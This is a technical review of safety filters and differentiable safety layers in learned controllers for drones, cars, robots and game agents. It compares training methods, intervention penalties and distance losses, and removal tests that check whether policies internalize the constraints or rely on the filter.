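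The results for smoothness followed the same pattern. When a filter repeatedly has to correct a policy's commands, the commands can oscillate (*chattering*). Training with the filter cut the commands' rate of change by up to 75% compared with the unpenalized baseline, but by only 7.8% compared with the smoothest penalized one. On the real drone, commands changed 7% faster after training with the filter than with the penalized baseline.

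The filter made a much larger difference to safety during training. With all three changes, the simulated drone violated a constraint in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 67% for the penalized baseline with the fewest violations. The remaining violations occurred because the filter's constraints had some slack. Filtering also reduced the amount of practice needed, although each simulated training step took five times as long. These advantages would matter more to someone training a real vehicle than to developers who train driving planners in simulation or from recordings.

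In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) tested a layer that passes gradients to the network. Their simulated drone flies through narrow mazes using laser distance measurements. The network proposes an acceleration in two directions, and the layer moves this proposal into an ellipse of safe accelerations in ten fixed calculation steps.

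One network was trained through the safety layer, with a loss on the executed control and a second loss, weighted at one tenth, on the control it proposed. Another was trained to match the expert directly, and the layer was added afterwards. Both had the same data, starting weights and number of updates. The table shows how many of 108 test flights reached the goal with the layer on.

| Training examples | Trained with the layer | Layer added afterwards |
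|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 60 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 102 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 102 |

None of these flights hit a wall, and the unsuccessful ones ran out of time. Joint training did much better than the added layer with the smallest dataset and slightly worse with the larger ones. The 108 flights cover six mazes, three training runs and six starting states, and every count in the table is a multiple of six. This suggests that the six starts in a given maze usually succeeded or failed together, so each figure would represent only about 18 independent outcomes. The added layer's advantage with more data would then be only one or two outcomes, compared with seven for joint training in the top row.

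A plausible reason for the pattern is that the expert's own commands always lay inside the safe ellipse. More data improves imitation, and a network that imitates the expert well gains less from adapting to the layer. If driving planners behave the same way, joint training would help most where demonstrations are scarce. Neither of the car studies above included a matched test of this kind.

### Getting stuck

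The maze flights also show how a filtered vehicle can fail without an accident. At one bend, the layer added after training stopped the drone. Its laser readings then stayed the same, so the network output the same acceleration and the layer reduced it to zero again. In the same position, the network trained with the layer output a similar forward acceleration but a different sideways one. Because the ellipse links the two directions, the layer left enough forward acceleration for the drone to move on.

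A point where a filter holds a vehicle still, away from its goal, is an *undesired equilibrium*. For example, a point robot may have a controller that always steers it towards its goal, with an obstacle of 1 m radius centred 3 m from that goal. At the far side of the obstacle, 4 m from the goal, the controller steers the robot straight into the obstacle, and the filter cuts its velocity to zero. If the controller corrects forward and sideways offsets equally strongly, a slight nudge sends the robot sliding around the obstacle. If it corrects sideways offsets more than four times as strongly as forward ones, it pulls the robot back to the same spot after a slight nudge. Both controllers reach the goal when there is no obstacle, and the filter prevents collisions with either one, but only the first gets the robot past the obstacle.

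Chen and colleagues remove such traps by tuning the controller and the filter together. Each update simulates the filtered system from 512 starting points, scores how closely and quickly it approaches the goal, and differentiates that score with respect to the controller, the barrier gain and the weights on the corrections. The barrier function stays fixed, so tuning can't change the safe set. If the controller is stable without the filter, the update rule also keeps it so throughout training.

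The tuning method was tested on three simulated problems in which a point robot moves in a plane. In the hardest, with five elliptical obstacles inside a box, the initial system had three stable equilibria where the robot could get stuck. After tuning, every sampled trajectory reached the goal. Some unwanted equilibria remained, but all were unstable, so a small disturbance would free the robot. With a linear controller, one such equilibrium is unavoidable even around a single round obstacle.

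The method covers only linear systems with linear controllers, so it doesn't apply directly to a neural driving planner. Chen and colleagues also didn't test how much tuning the controller alone achieves, which is enough to free the robot in the example above.

Joint training doesn't automatically remove these traps. In the driving tests described earlier, most runs of a single BarrierNet ended with the car stopped in front of the parked vehicle, even though its network had been trained with the layer. The loss may be part of the reason. BarrierNet's loss compares individual commands with an expert's, and a car that brakes slightly too hard at each step can match those commands fairly well and still never get past the parked vehicle. Chen and colleagues use a loss that scores the whole trajectory, which penalizes a robot for stopping short of its goal.

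### Soft safety costs

Some jointly trained driving systems have no hard constraint. In *Differentiable Model Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Mobility at Urban Intersections* (Song and Zhang, 2025), each vehicle predicts the result of its proposed action ten steps ahead, and a learned critic scores the danger. The vehicle then changes its action by one gradient step to lower the score. This makes the action less dangerous according to the critic, but doesn't ensure that it meets any limit.

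Song and Zhang's method, which uses a gradient step to make corrections, had a collision rate of 4.8% in a simulated intersection shared by cars and delivery robots. The same reinforcement learning method without safety measures had a rate of 18.5%, and a method that forbids any action predicted to cause a collision had a rate of 7.1%. Replacing the gradient step with a fixed push raised the rate from 4.8% to 6.1%. The gradient therefore seems to give better corrections, but Song and Zhang did not test adding the corrections only after training.

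*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the safety cost inside the planner. One network predicts how nearby road users will move and produces an initial plan. An optimizer then adjusts the plan to reduce a weighted sum of costs for speed, comfort and closeness to other road users. Gradients pass back through the optimizer to the network and to all the cost weights except the collision weight, which is fixed at a large value so that training can't lower it in favour of comfort.

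In tests, the optimizer considers ten possible futures and penalizes the worst tenth, which is the single worst one. If the required clearance is 8 m and the car would pass within 6 m of another vehicle in that future, the penalty applies to the 2 m shortfall. The problem always has a solution, unlike one with conflicting hard constraints, but a large enough reduction in the other terms of the objective can outweigh the penalty. During training the optimizer is given only one future, so the planner isn't trained on the worst-case penalty that it uses on the road.

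Meng and colleagues tested their planner on 100 scenarios from each of two datasets of real traffic, with the other road users replaying their recorded movements. On the Waymo data, it completed 96% without colliding or leaving the route, compared with 67% for an earlier planner called DIPP. On Argoverse 2, it completed 92% and DIPP completed 93%. DIPP also trains its predictor and planner jointly, so neither comparison measures the value of joint training.

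The ablations, all on the Waymo data, don't measure the effect of joint training either. Success fell to 92% with fixed cost weights, to 91% with a simple motion model in place of the learned predictions, and to 66% when the optimizer started from an empty plan instead of the network's initial plan. The network learns to predict on its own for the first 80 of its 100 training epochs. Stopping there would have given a baseline without joint training, but the paper reports no such test.

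## Whether the planner learns the constraint or leaves it to the layer

Suppose that in the car-following example the expert brakes at 0.5 m/s² with a gap of 40 m, and that after training the car does the same. The executed control is now correct, but it could have become correct in three quite different ways:

- The planner proposes −0.5 m/s², and the layer leaves the proposal alone.
- The planner proposes +1 m/s², and the layer, whose fixed gain happens to allow at most −0.5 m/s², corrects it.
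- The planner proposes +1 m/s², as it did before training, but training has lowered a learned gain from 1 to 0.775, so the layer now brakes as hard as the expert.

Only the first planner might manage without the layer. A planner has *internalized* a constraint if its proposals satisfy that constraint in closed loop with the layer off, where the car executes each proposal and the planner must continue from the resulting state. *Reliance on the layer* is the loss of safety or task success from switching the layer off. This reliance is severe in the second and third cases, since a car that kept accelerating at 1 m/s² from this position would hit the vehicle ahead after 5.8 seconds.

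In the third case, the entire effect of training is in the gain, so resetting it to 1 returns the executed control to 0, its value before training. If the expert instead accelerates at 1 m/s² at this gap, training raises the gain to 1.45, and the layer lets the planner's proposal of +1 m/s² through. The layer no longer intervenes, but the planner's proposal is the same as before training.

### Telling the outcomes apart

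The easiest measurement is to count the layer's interventions and record their size, since the layer already computes both. A more direct test is to switch the layer off and let the car drive. Engineers can also hold the planner fixed and change the constraint, for instance by resetting learned gains to their starting values.

| Outcome | Interventions with the layer on | Layer switched off | Learned gains reset |
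|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals are safe | None, or few and small | Car stays safe | Driving hardly changes |
| Layer corrects unsafe proposals | Often many, sometimes few | Car breaks the constraint | Does not apply to fixed gains |
| Learned gains absorb the correction | Many or few | Depends on the proposals | Driving or the number of interventions changes |

If the layer never intervenes during a run, the planner met the constraint by itself in that run, and the car would have driven the same way without the layer. A low intervention rate isn't enough to conclude this, because the first missing correction would put the car in a state it never reached with the layer on, and what the planner would propose there is unknown.

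The intervention rate also averages over a lot of easy driving, so it can be low even when the planner would crash without the layer. At ten commands per second, an hour's drive has 36,000 steps. If the planner drives well but fails to brake for one slow car, the layer may have to intervene for three seconds, or 30 steps, which is less than 0.1% of the drive.

Learned gains distort the intervention rate further. When the planner proposes to hold 20 m/s, a layer with a gain of 0.5 first intervenes at a gap of 44 m, while a layer with a gain of 2 first intervenes at 38 m. Raising the gain removes 15 interventions from the approach, even though the planner's proposals are unchanged.

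A high intervention rate can also mislead, because the size of the corrections matters as well as their number. A planner that exceeds the layer's limit by 0.01 m/s² at every step has an intervention rate of 100%, but with the layer off and a gain of 1, it would end up at most 1.8 cm too close to its leader.

A racing experiment shows how little the rate may reveal. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, trained policies for a simulated car and tested them without a filter. Early in training, nearly every test run broke a constraint. By the end, with their best method, about 1% did. Yet throughout training, the filter would have corrected the policy in only 6–7.5% of the states they sampled. (They drew these states from the training data and a fixed set, so this is not a closed-loop rate.)

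Raising the required headway from 1.8 to 2 seconds may lead to more interventions even if the planner had learned to keep 1.8 seconds without the layer. An increase in interventions after changing the constraint therefore doesn't show that the planner relied on the layer before.

### The argument for reliance

The argument that joint training leads the planner to rely on the layer assumes that the loss depends only on the executed control, as in the original BarrierNet, and that the layer maps many different proposals to the same executed control (action aliasing). Under these assumptions, a safe proposal and an unsafe one that the layer corrects to the same control have the same loss.

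This happened to the planner with the learned gain. Its loss is zero while its proposal is still +1 m/s², so training on this example changes nothing further.

This shows only that training need not make the proposals safe. The loss can be zero for a proposal of +1 or −0.5, and which one training produces depends on where training started and what the planner learned from other situations.

The problem remains when a reward replaces the expert. The theorem on perfect filters described earlier implies that training can reach the best safe performance without a safety term, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. A planner can therefore be optimal with the filter on and still make unsafe proposals.

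### Where the premises fail

#### Losses on the proposals

The first premise is false for the two jointly trained car systems described earlier. Xiao and colleagues' camera-based system has direct losses on the speed and steering angle it uses to derive the proposal. Xiong and colleagues compare the proposed steering with the expert's and give no weight to the same comparison for the corrected steering.

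In the car-following example, a direct loss of ½(proposal + 0.5)² gives the proposal a gradient of 1.5 and moves it to −0.5 m/s², whatever the layer does. If a loss on the executed control remains and the gain is trainable, the gain changes too. With equal weights and learning rates, the gain approaches 0.775 before the proposal has moved far. The planner then ends up with a safe proposal and a tighter constraint than it needed.

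Direct losses weaken the argument without disposing of it. The camera-based planner had them and still proposed commands that needed correction close to obstacles.

#### Safe demonstrations

If the loss depends only on the executed control, an expert who always drives safely isn't enough to teach the planner to do the same, because an unsafe proposal may receive no gradient towards the expert's safe command.

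Safe demonstrations help if the proposal starts out safe. Because the layer's constraints are linear, every command on the straight line from a safe proposal to the expert's safe command is also safe. Training on that example can therefore move the proposal to the expert's command without activating the constraint. But it can't bring back a proposal that is already well outside the safe set. This is a reason to train the network to imitate the expert before switching the layer on, as Xiong and colleagues do.

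Cao and Borrelli used their racing simulation to test whether safe demonstrations are enough when there is a direct loss on the proposals. Their expert, a model predictive controller, broke a constraint in 31 of 120 runs by straying too far from the track's centre or turning too far from its direction. Adding a filter to the expert removed all the violations and made its laps about 1% slower.

They then trained networks to copy the expert with and without its filter, and tested the networks without one. Copying the unfiltered expert led to violations in 55 of 360 runs, and copying the filtered one in 24. Filtering the demonstrations therefore cut violations by more than half but did not eliminate them. A plain imitation loss does not depend on whether an error is dangerous. Where the filter had corrected the expert, the label also lies on or near the edge of the safe set, so a small error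 can cross it.

#### Weights shared with the gain

In practice, one network usually computes both the proposal and the gain, although the argument assumes that training can adjust them independently. In the systems of Xiao and colleagues and of Xiong and colleagues, both come from the same internal features, so a gradient that reaches the network only through the gain can still change the proposal.

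Whether this makes the proposal safer depends on how the network happens to compute it. Suppose a single feature h, currently equal to 1, sets both the gain and the proposal. Training lowers h to 0.775 to correct the executed control, and the proposal falls from +1 to +0.775 m/s², which is safer but still unsafe. If the network instead computes the proposal as 2 − h, the same update raises it to +1.225 m/s².

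Sharing also links different situations, so an update that makes the planner brake behind a lorry may make it brake behind a bus as well. In this way, a planner could learn safe proposals in situations where its own gradient is zero. But updates also spread to states that need no correction. When Cao and Borrelli took training steps meant only to correct unsafe actions, these states accounted for 88–95% of the squared change in the network's outputs.

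### A filter in the environment or in the policy

In reinforcement learning, the effect of aliasing depends on whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the policy, two arrangements that Markgraf and colleagues compare. If it is part of the environment, the algorithm records the proposal as the action, and the filter's effect appears only in what happens next. When the filter is part of the policy, which makes it a safety layer proper, the algorithm records the executed control as the action and passes gradients through the filter.

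The best achievable return in the filtered environment is provably the same as the best return of any safe policy in the original environment. Whether the filter is counted as part of the policy or the environment, each step runs from the state to the proposal, the executed control, and then the next state and reward. Any safe policy can also run in the filtered environment, because the filter leaves safe proposals unchanged. The theorem doesn't establish whether an optimal policy's proposals are safe. Policies with unsafe proposals can be optimal too, because of aliasing, where the filter maps different proposals to the same executed control.

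For A2C and similar algorithms, the two arrangements also give identical updates, as explained earlier. The pendulum results confirm this, as both arrangements had an average return of −177.09 and 170.03 interventions per test run.

#### The flat critic and the missing gradient

The arrangements differ for algorithms such as TD3, which combine a deterministic policy with a critic that estimates the value of actions. With the filter in the environment, the critic evaluates the planner's proposals before they are filtered. All proposals that the filter moves to the same boundary point lead to the same next state and reward, so they have the same true value. A critic that has learned this value perfectly is therefore flat along the line from the boundary point out to the proposal, and provides no gradient to move the proposal back. At a corner of the safe set, it is flat over a wedge of proposals.

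In practice, the critic is only an approximation and may slope in a region where it should be flat. This error can help if the slope leads the planner out of that region.

When the filter is part of the policy, the critic rates only safe actions, which removes this cause of flatness. But the gradient then passes through the filter, whose rank-deficient Jacobian removes the component perpendicular to the boundary, however good the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more harm in this arrangement.

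They illustrate the difference by updating a policy 50 times at a single state of a simulated drone, where the best action is safe. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action. With the filter in the environment, it settled on an unsafe action, which the filter corrected to one that was still not the best. With the filter in the policy, it made no progress in the perpendicular direction.

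#### Why the missing gradient is correct

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that the gradient must include the projection if the aim is to improve the executed control. The missing component is therefore not a mistake to repair, and an algorithm that leaves out the projection generally has a biased gradient.

A correct gradient for the executed control can fail to make the planner's proposals safe. In the earlier example with acceleration and steering, training stalled at an unsafe proposal because the projection removed part of the gradient. If the algorithm skipped the projection, repeated updates would reduce both the proposed acceleration and steering until they matched the expert's safe command.

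This shortcut works because the expert's command is safe. If the expert instead accelerated at 1 m/s² in the car-following example while a fixed layer allowed at most 0, the executed control would stay at 0 and the error at 1, so the updates would keep raising the proposal without limit.

Gros and colleagues also consider algorithms that have no separate policy network and simply choose the action with the highest critic value. Projecting that action onto the safe set doesn't generally give the best safe action, so they recommend searching for the highest-value action within the safe set instead. The search never proposes an unsafe action that needs correcting, and without a policy network there is no planner that could learn the constraint.

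#### Random proposals

With a stochastic policy, the algorithm doesn't need the filter's derivative. Gros and colleagues show that the gradient is unbiased if it combines the probability of the original random proposal with the value of the executed control. Random sampling can also provide information that a local gradient lacks. If the planner draws its acceleration from a normal distribution with mean +1 and standard deviation 1 m/s², about 16% of its proposals fall below a limit of 0. If braking earns a higher reward, those draws lower the mean. With a mean of +3, only about one draw in 700 is safe, and learning could be very slow.

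The same randomness may favour unsafe proposals when the best safe action lies on the limit itself. With a mean of 0, half of the draws brake unnecessarily, and the executed acceleration averages −0.4 m/s². With a mean of +3, the filter cuts almost every draw to exactly 0, so the planner does better by proposing accelerations well beyond the limit.

### Penalties and distance losses

The obvious remedy is an *intervention penalty*, which lowers the reward at each step by w‖u_prop − u*‖², where u_prop is the proposed control, u* is the executed control and w is a chosen weight. Proposals that the layer corrects to the same control then receive different rewards. In the car-following example with a limit of 0, a proposal of +1 m/s² reduces the reward by w, a proposal of +3 m/s² reduces it by 9w, and a safe proposal doesn't reduce it.

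Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, who used such a penalty for the drone described earlier, argue that an optimal policy would then never trigger the filter. If a policy does trigger it, another policy could propose the executed control directly, drive identically and avoid the penalty. In principle, any positive penalty weight is therefore enough to stop the policy from triggering the filter, without reducing performance.

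Training rarely finds the optimum, however, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge that the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions. They accept this because they intend to keep the filter on. With random exploration, a planner that aims exactly at the limit is penalized on about half of its samples, so it learns to stay back from the limit, which may reduce performance.

A *distance loss* adds the same squared distance to the policy's training loss instead of the reward. For a fixed set of safe controls, its gradient is proportional to u_prop − u*, so it doesn't require differentiating through the filter. In the example, it pulls a proposal of +1 m/s² towards 0. The pull weakens as the proposal approaches the limit and vanishes there, so the distance loss alone can bring a proposal to the edge of the safe set but no further. If the best action lies inside the set, the ordinary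 loss has to move the proposal the rest of the way.

If gradients from the distance loss reach a learned gain, training will loosen the constraint as well as correct the proposal. For example, raising the gain from 1 to 1.45 reduces the distance between a proposal of +1 and the executed control to zero. Treating the executed control as a fixed target, as Xiong and colleagues do, prevents this.

A distance loss concerns only the current proposal, whereas a penalty in the reward also discourages actions that lead to interventions later. The reward penalty can therefore move proposals into the interior of the safe set. To get the same advantage with a filter inside the policy, Markgraf and colleagues propose a *penalty critic*, a separate network that predicts the total future penalty for a given proposal. Its gradient reaches the planner without passing through the filter.

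#### Benchmark results

Markgraf and colleagues tested these remedies on four simulated tasks, none of which involves a car: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a drone, steering a point past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained seven policies for each setting and tried four weights from 0.1 to 2. The table shows the mean return with TD3 and, in brackets, the mean number of interventions per test run. Returns closer to zero are better. Each remedy is shown with its best weight.

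| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 (0.0) | −13.2 (0.0) | −10.5 (4.1) | −8.1 (1.3) | −7.5 (16.5) |
| Drone | −49.4 (194) | −42.8 (46) | −66.3 (200) | −49.3 (193) | −44.3 (135) |
| Navigation | −34.2 (84) | −32.7 (80) | −51.3 (82) | −26.1 (44) | −31.0 (43) |
| Building energy | −16.1 (17) | −18.7 (3) | −26.5 (23) | −13.6 (16) | −12.6 (12) |

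Without a remedy, the filter in the policy did worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs failed to converge. This fits the theory. Both remedies improved its return on every task, and at least one of them always matched or beat the reward penalty in statistical tests. The penalty critic did better where good performance and safety go together, as in balancing. The distance loss did better in navigation, where the shortest path runs along the edge of the safe set.

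Return often improved without a similar drop in interventions. On the drone task, the distance loss raised the return by 17 points, but the filter still intervened 193 times per run, down from 200. The count never exceeds 200, so the filter appears to have intervened at nearly every step. The policy had learned to make proposals that worked well after correction. On the pendulum, the penalty critic gave the best return but four times as many interventions as training with no remedy.

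The reward penalty also lowered the return in some tasks. With a weight of 1, it eliminated the filter's interventions in the building task, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. On the pendulum, a weight of 2 reduced the return from −11.5 to −45.5, although the filter had hardly ever intervened without the penalty.

A penalty on interventions doesn't always reduce them. In the navigation task with A2C, a penalty with a weight of 1 raised interventions from 57 to 100 per run, and the return fell from −19.5 to −50.2. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the trouble in this task to the difficulty of weighing performance against safety.

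The spread between runs is often as large as the differences between these figures. The distance-loss results for the building task are identical for TD3 and A2C to the last digit, so one set is almost certainly a copying error. Markgraf and colleagues didn't test the policies with the filter off, so it is unknown whether the drone policy with 46 interventions would fly more safely without it than the one with 193.

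#### When training stalls

Aliasing can prevent a planner from learning. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to balance a pole on a moving cart, with the filter as part of the environment. Four of ten runs failed to learn, ending with returns between 8 and 32, while the others reached about 136.

In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of possible actions to a single executed action. The critic's rating varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range of actions, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run. This is an extreme case of the flat critic that Markgraf and colleagues describe.

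An intervention penalty with a weight of 0.3 fixed all four failing runs without affecting the runs that were already working. With a weight of 1, one run recovered only partly. Kushwaha and Biron also trained drone policies with the penalty, and these were nearly safe with the filter off. Policies trained with a penalty can therefore propose actions that are safe in closed loop, at least in simple simulations.

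#### Distance losses for cars

Xiong and colleagues use a distance loss to pull the proposed steering towards the corrected steering. The loss applies only when the proposal's predicted risk exceeds the expert's by a set margin and also exceeds the car's handling or tyre limit by more than a small tolerance.

Under this condition, if the expert briefly exceeded the handling limit by 20%, the planner may do the same without incurring this loss, even though the layer would try to correct it. The planner learns to take about as much risk as the expert, which isn't quite the same as learning the layer's constraint. The loss also has weights of only 0.03 and 0.05, far below those of the imitation losses. Xiong and colleagues don't report how often the layer intervenes, so it is hard to say how much their planner still needs it.

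Cao and Borrelli studied distance losses more systematically. They proved that adding a distance loss to the imitation loss can't fully enforce the constraint if the expert's command is unsafe. Suppose the expert accelerates at 1 m/s² where the limit is 0. For a planner command u, the combined loss ½(u − 1)² + ½λu² is smallest at u = 1/(1 + λ), which is above the limit for any finite weight λ. It is 0.5 for a weight of 1 and 0.09 for a weight of 10.

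Their alternative trains for the two aims in separate steps. After each imitation step, it takes up to eight further steps that only reduce the distance between the network's actions and their corrected versions, recomputing the corrections before each one. This doesn't require differentiating the filter. The table compares the methods on the racing task, with the filter off during the tests.

| Training | Runs with a violation | Lap time |
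|---|---|---|
| Copying the unfiltered expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Copying the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Distance loss added to imitation, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Separate safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The separate steps produced about a sixth of the violation rate that an added distance loss did, at practically the same speed. Some of this reduction came from extra computation. With the same number of safety updates and the same weight, the added loss led to violations in 5.7% of runs, and laps were slower.

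However, the theory doesn't explain the result. It predicts that a larger weight makes the added loss safer, but raising the weight from 0.1 to 10 increased violations from 5.8% to 20.7%. Cao and Borrelli acknowledge that racing doesn't meet the conditions of their proofs, mainly because so few states need correcting.

Cao and Borrelli traced the filter's benefit to the training data. During training, the network drives the car part of the time, and the expert supplies the right command for each state it reaches. A network that has taken safety steps reaches different states, and the expert's commands there seem to be safer to copy. When Cao and Borrelli trained new networks by plain imitation on data collected this way, only 13 of 360 runs had a violation, compared with 110 when the data came from an ordinary imitation policy. In this experiment, then, much of the filter's benefit came from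 changing where the car went during training.

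## What happens when the layer is removed

In a removal test, researchers switch off the safety layer and let the vehicle drive with the planner's trained weights unchanged. Such tests on simulated robots, drones and game-playing agents have produced results ranging from a few extra collisions to failure in every episode. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether training penalized the planner for proposals that the layer had to correct.

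### Training with and without a penalty

Yang and colleagues made the most informative comparison when they tested CBF-RL on a simulated point robot, which has to reach a goal in a walled area with obstacles. The policy sets the robot's velocity, and the start, goal and obstacles change position between episodes. The barrier function is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. This is not a driving task, and training didn't differentiate through the filter.

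They trained four policies and tested each in 1,000 random environments. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter nearly always succeeded with the filter on. With the filter off, it did worse than a policy trained without one. A likely reason is that the reward for both policies included a penalty for collisions, but only the unfiltered policy had collisions to learn from. The filtered policy could head for an obstacle and still get past it, because the filter changed its velocity.

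The penalty made a far larger difference than the filter. It is 100 times the sum of the amount by which the proposal violates the barrier condition and a term, capped at 1, that grows with the size of the correction. If the filter has to change the velocity by 0.5 units, the penalty for that step is about 113, whereas a collision subtracts 1 from the reward and a step straight towards the goal at top speed adds 20. Without the penalty, the policy lost little reward for colliding, so a larger deduction for collisions might have closed part of the gap between 51.4% and 91.9%.

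When tested with the filter off, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded in 92.7% of environments, compared with 91.9% for the policy trained with the penalty alone. That difference is eight environments in 1,000 and could easily be chance. Training with the filter may help more when the robot's motion is unpredictable. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with random velocity disturbances whose standard deviation was 20% of top speed. The policy trained with both then succeeded in 91.7% of environments, and the one trained with the penalty alone in 87.6%. Chance in the choice of test environments probably doesn't explain a four-point gap, but variation between training runs might, and the results don't include the spread over runs.

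The filter's clearer benefit came during training. Both policies trained with it learned faster and avoided safety violations while they learned.

The policy trained with both had mostly internalized safety, as Yang and colleagues describe, but switching its filter off still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. They also prove a bound on how far the barrier function can fall in a simulation with discrete time steps, but the bound applies only to the filtered robot.

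It is unclear how a differentiable filter would have changed these results, but it might have made little difference. The policies were trained with PPO, which is related to A2C, and differentiating through the filter leaves A2C's updates unchanged, as explained earlier.

#### The humanoid robot

Yang and colleagues also trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real machine without a filter. In one task, the robot received velocity commands that would have made it walk into obstacles. It located the obstacles with a depth camera and changed its velocity to avoid them.

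The other task was climbing stairs, and the barrier function was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The robot couldn't see the stairs and had to judge them from the motion of its own body. With the policy trained using both the filter and the penalty, it climbed risers 30 cm high and several outdoor staircases. With a policy trained using neither, it caught its feet on the 30 cm risers and stumbled.

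These tests show that a policy can handle a complicated real robot after the filter is removed, but not how reliably, because they are demonstrations without success rates. They also don't separate the effect of the filter from that of the penalty, since the comparison policy had neither.

### A differentiable layer switched off

Yun and colleagues tested what happens when a differentiable layer is removed from a policy trained through it. Their simulated drone follows a vertical loop whose top lies above a 3 m ceiling, so perfect tracking would break the constraint. They flew the best-tracking of ten trained policies for 1,000 episodes with the layer on and 1,000 with it off. They also added the layer to the policy that joint training had started from, which had learned to follow the loop without a ceiling.

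| Policy | Episodes without a violation | Position error | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained through the layer, layer on | 100% | 0.50 m | 0.63 m/s |
| Trained through the layer, layer off | 0% | 0.84 m | 2.11 m/s |
| Trained without the layer, layer on | 100% | 0.91 m | 1.12 m/s |

With the layer off, the drone exceeded its height limit in every episode. The highest point of each flight was on average 0.49 m above the limit, though Yun and colleagues call the overshoots small.

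Tracking also got worse, which is more surprising because the drone was now free to follow the whole loop, including the part above the ceiling. The policy had evidently learned to make proposals that worked well only after correction. The same could happen to the car described earlier, whose planner learned to propose a steering command of 1.8 because the layer would reduce it to 1. Without the layer, the car would turn far too sharply.

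The drone is a severe case because its reward always favoured flying above the ceiling, and no penalty discouraged proposals to do so. A planner that imitates a driver who keeps a safe distance has less reason to propose unsafe commands. The test also covers only one trained policy. It doesn't include the original policy flying without the layer, so it can't show whether joint training made the proposals less safe.

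### Where a penalty is not enough

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (November 2026) tested removing the safety filter from a team of simulated robots in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. The robots start on a circle and have to reach the opposite side, so they all pass through the middle, where there are obstacles. During training, one central filter corrects the whole team's commands.

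In the hardest setting, with three robots and four obstacles, a policy trained with the filter but no penalty had a collision in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was off. Every robot still reached its goal, so a test that recorded only arrivals would not have detected the collisions.

Gadipudi and colleagues also trained policies with both the filter and CBF-RL's penalty. Without the filter, a single robot collided in at most 4% of episodes. With three robots that controlled their acceleration, there were collisions in 23–67% of episodes, depending on the number of obstacles and what the robots could observe. With four obstacles, at most about one robot in eight reached its goal, and turning the filter back on hardly helped. The researchers explain that the penalty discourages robots from approaching anything, and every route through a crowded crossing passes close to something. A planner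 merging into dense traffic might have the same difficulty.

This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result for a single robot. The new tests used soft actor-critic, whose critic rates actions, so action aliasing may have done more harm than it did with PPO.

#### Copying the filter

Gadipudi and colleagues propose a different way to prepare a policy to run without the safety layer. Their method has two parts, neither of which passes gradients through the quadratic program. The first part learns only from commands that the robots carried out, which avoids giving an unsafe proposal credit for the good outcome that followed its correction.

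The second part, *filter distillation*, fills a gap in the training data. A filter that prevents collisions also keeps the robots out of the states just before a collision, so the policy gets no practice there. The method creates such states artificially, with robots near obstacles or each other and getting closer. In each state, a simple goal-seeking controller proposes a command, the filter corrects it, and the policy learns to copy the corrected command.

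The next table shows the share of episodes with a collision when the filter is off. The policies were trained with three robots, and the last column gives their results with 16 robots, without retraining.

| Training | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic with the filter | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning from executed commands | 8.0% | 100% |
| Soft actor-critic and distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
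| Executed commands and distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 2.0% |

Distillation accounts for most of the safety. With 16 robots, distillation alone was the safest option, although fewer robots reached their goals (92.6%, against 99.6% for the full method). Distillation alone copies a filtered controller and doesn't learn from reward, so it can't improve on that controller.

With local sensing, the full method had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes across the settings it was trained for. In 17 of 18 test flights with three to five small real drones, every drone reached its goal without contact.

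A theorem connects the size of the policy's errors to safety. It covers robots that control their velocity directly. Suppose the policy lets the barrier function fall faster than the barrier condition allows, but never by more than ν. With a barrier gain of p, the barrier function then never drops below −ν/p. (The earlier figure of 1.8 cm, for a car that slightly exceeds its acceleration limit at every step, follows from the same formula.)

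Small errors therefore don't add up indefinitely. But the bound applies only if ν holds in every state the robot visits without the filter, and low training error ensures this only if the training states cover those states well. The collisions with 16 robots show how coverage can fail. For robots that control acceleration, the error from discrete time steps can use up most of the safety margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues rely on measurements instead of the theorem.

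### Earlier results with shields

Researchers had seen the same problem in agents that choose from a short list of actions. For these agents, a *shield* acts as a safety filter, blocking unsafe actions and letting the agent choose among the rest.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the video game Snake, in which a snake loses if it runs into its opponent or its own body. At each junction, a shield calculates the risk of a collision over the next several moves and blocks directions that are too dangerous. Some agents also received a penalty of 100 for each blocked direction, the same as for losing.

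The table shows the results for an agent whose reward encouraged it to cut off its opponent. Each figure is the number of wins in 1,000 games. The strict shield aims to block any direction with more than a 1% risk, and the lenient one blocks those with more than a 50% risk. All tests with a shield used the strict one.

| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
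| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalty | 741 | 925 |

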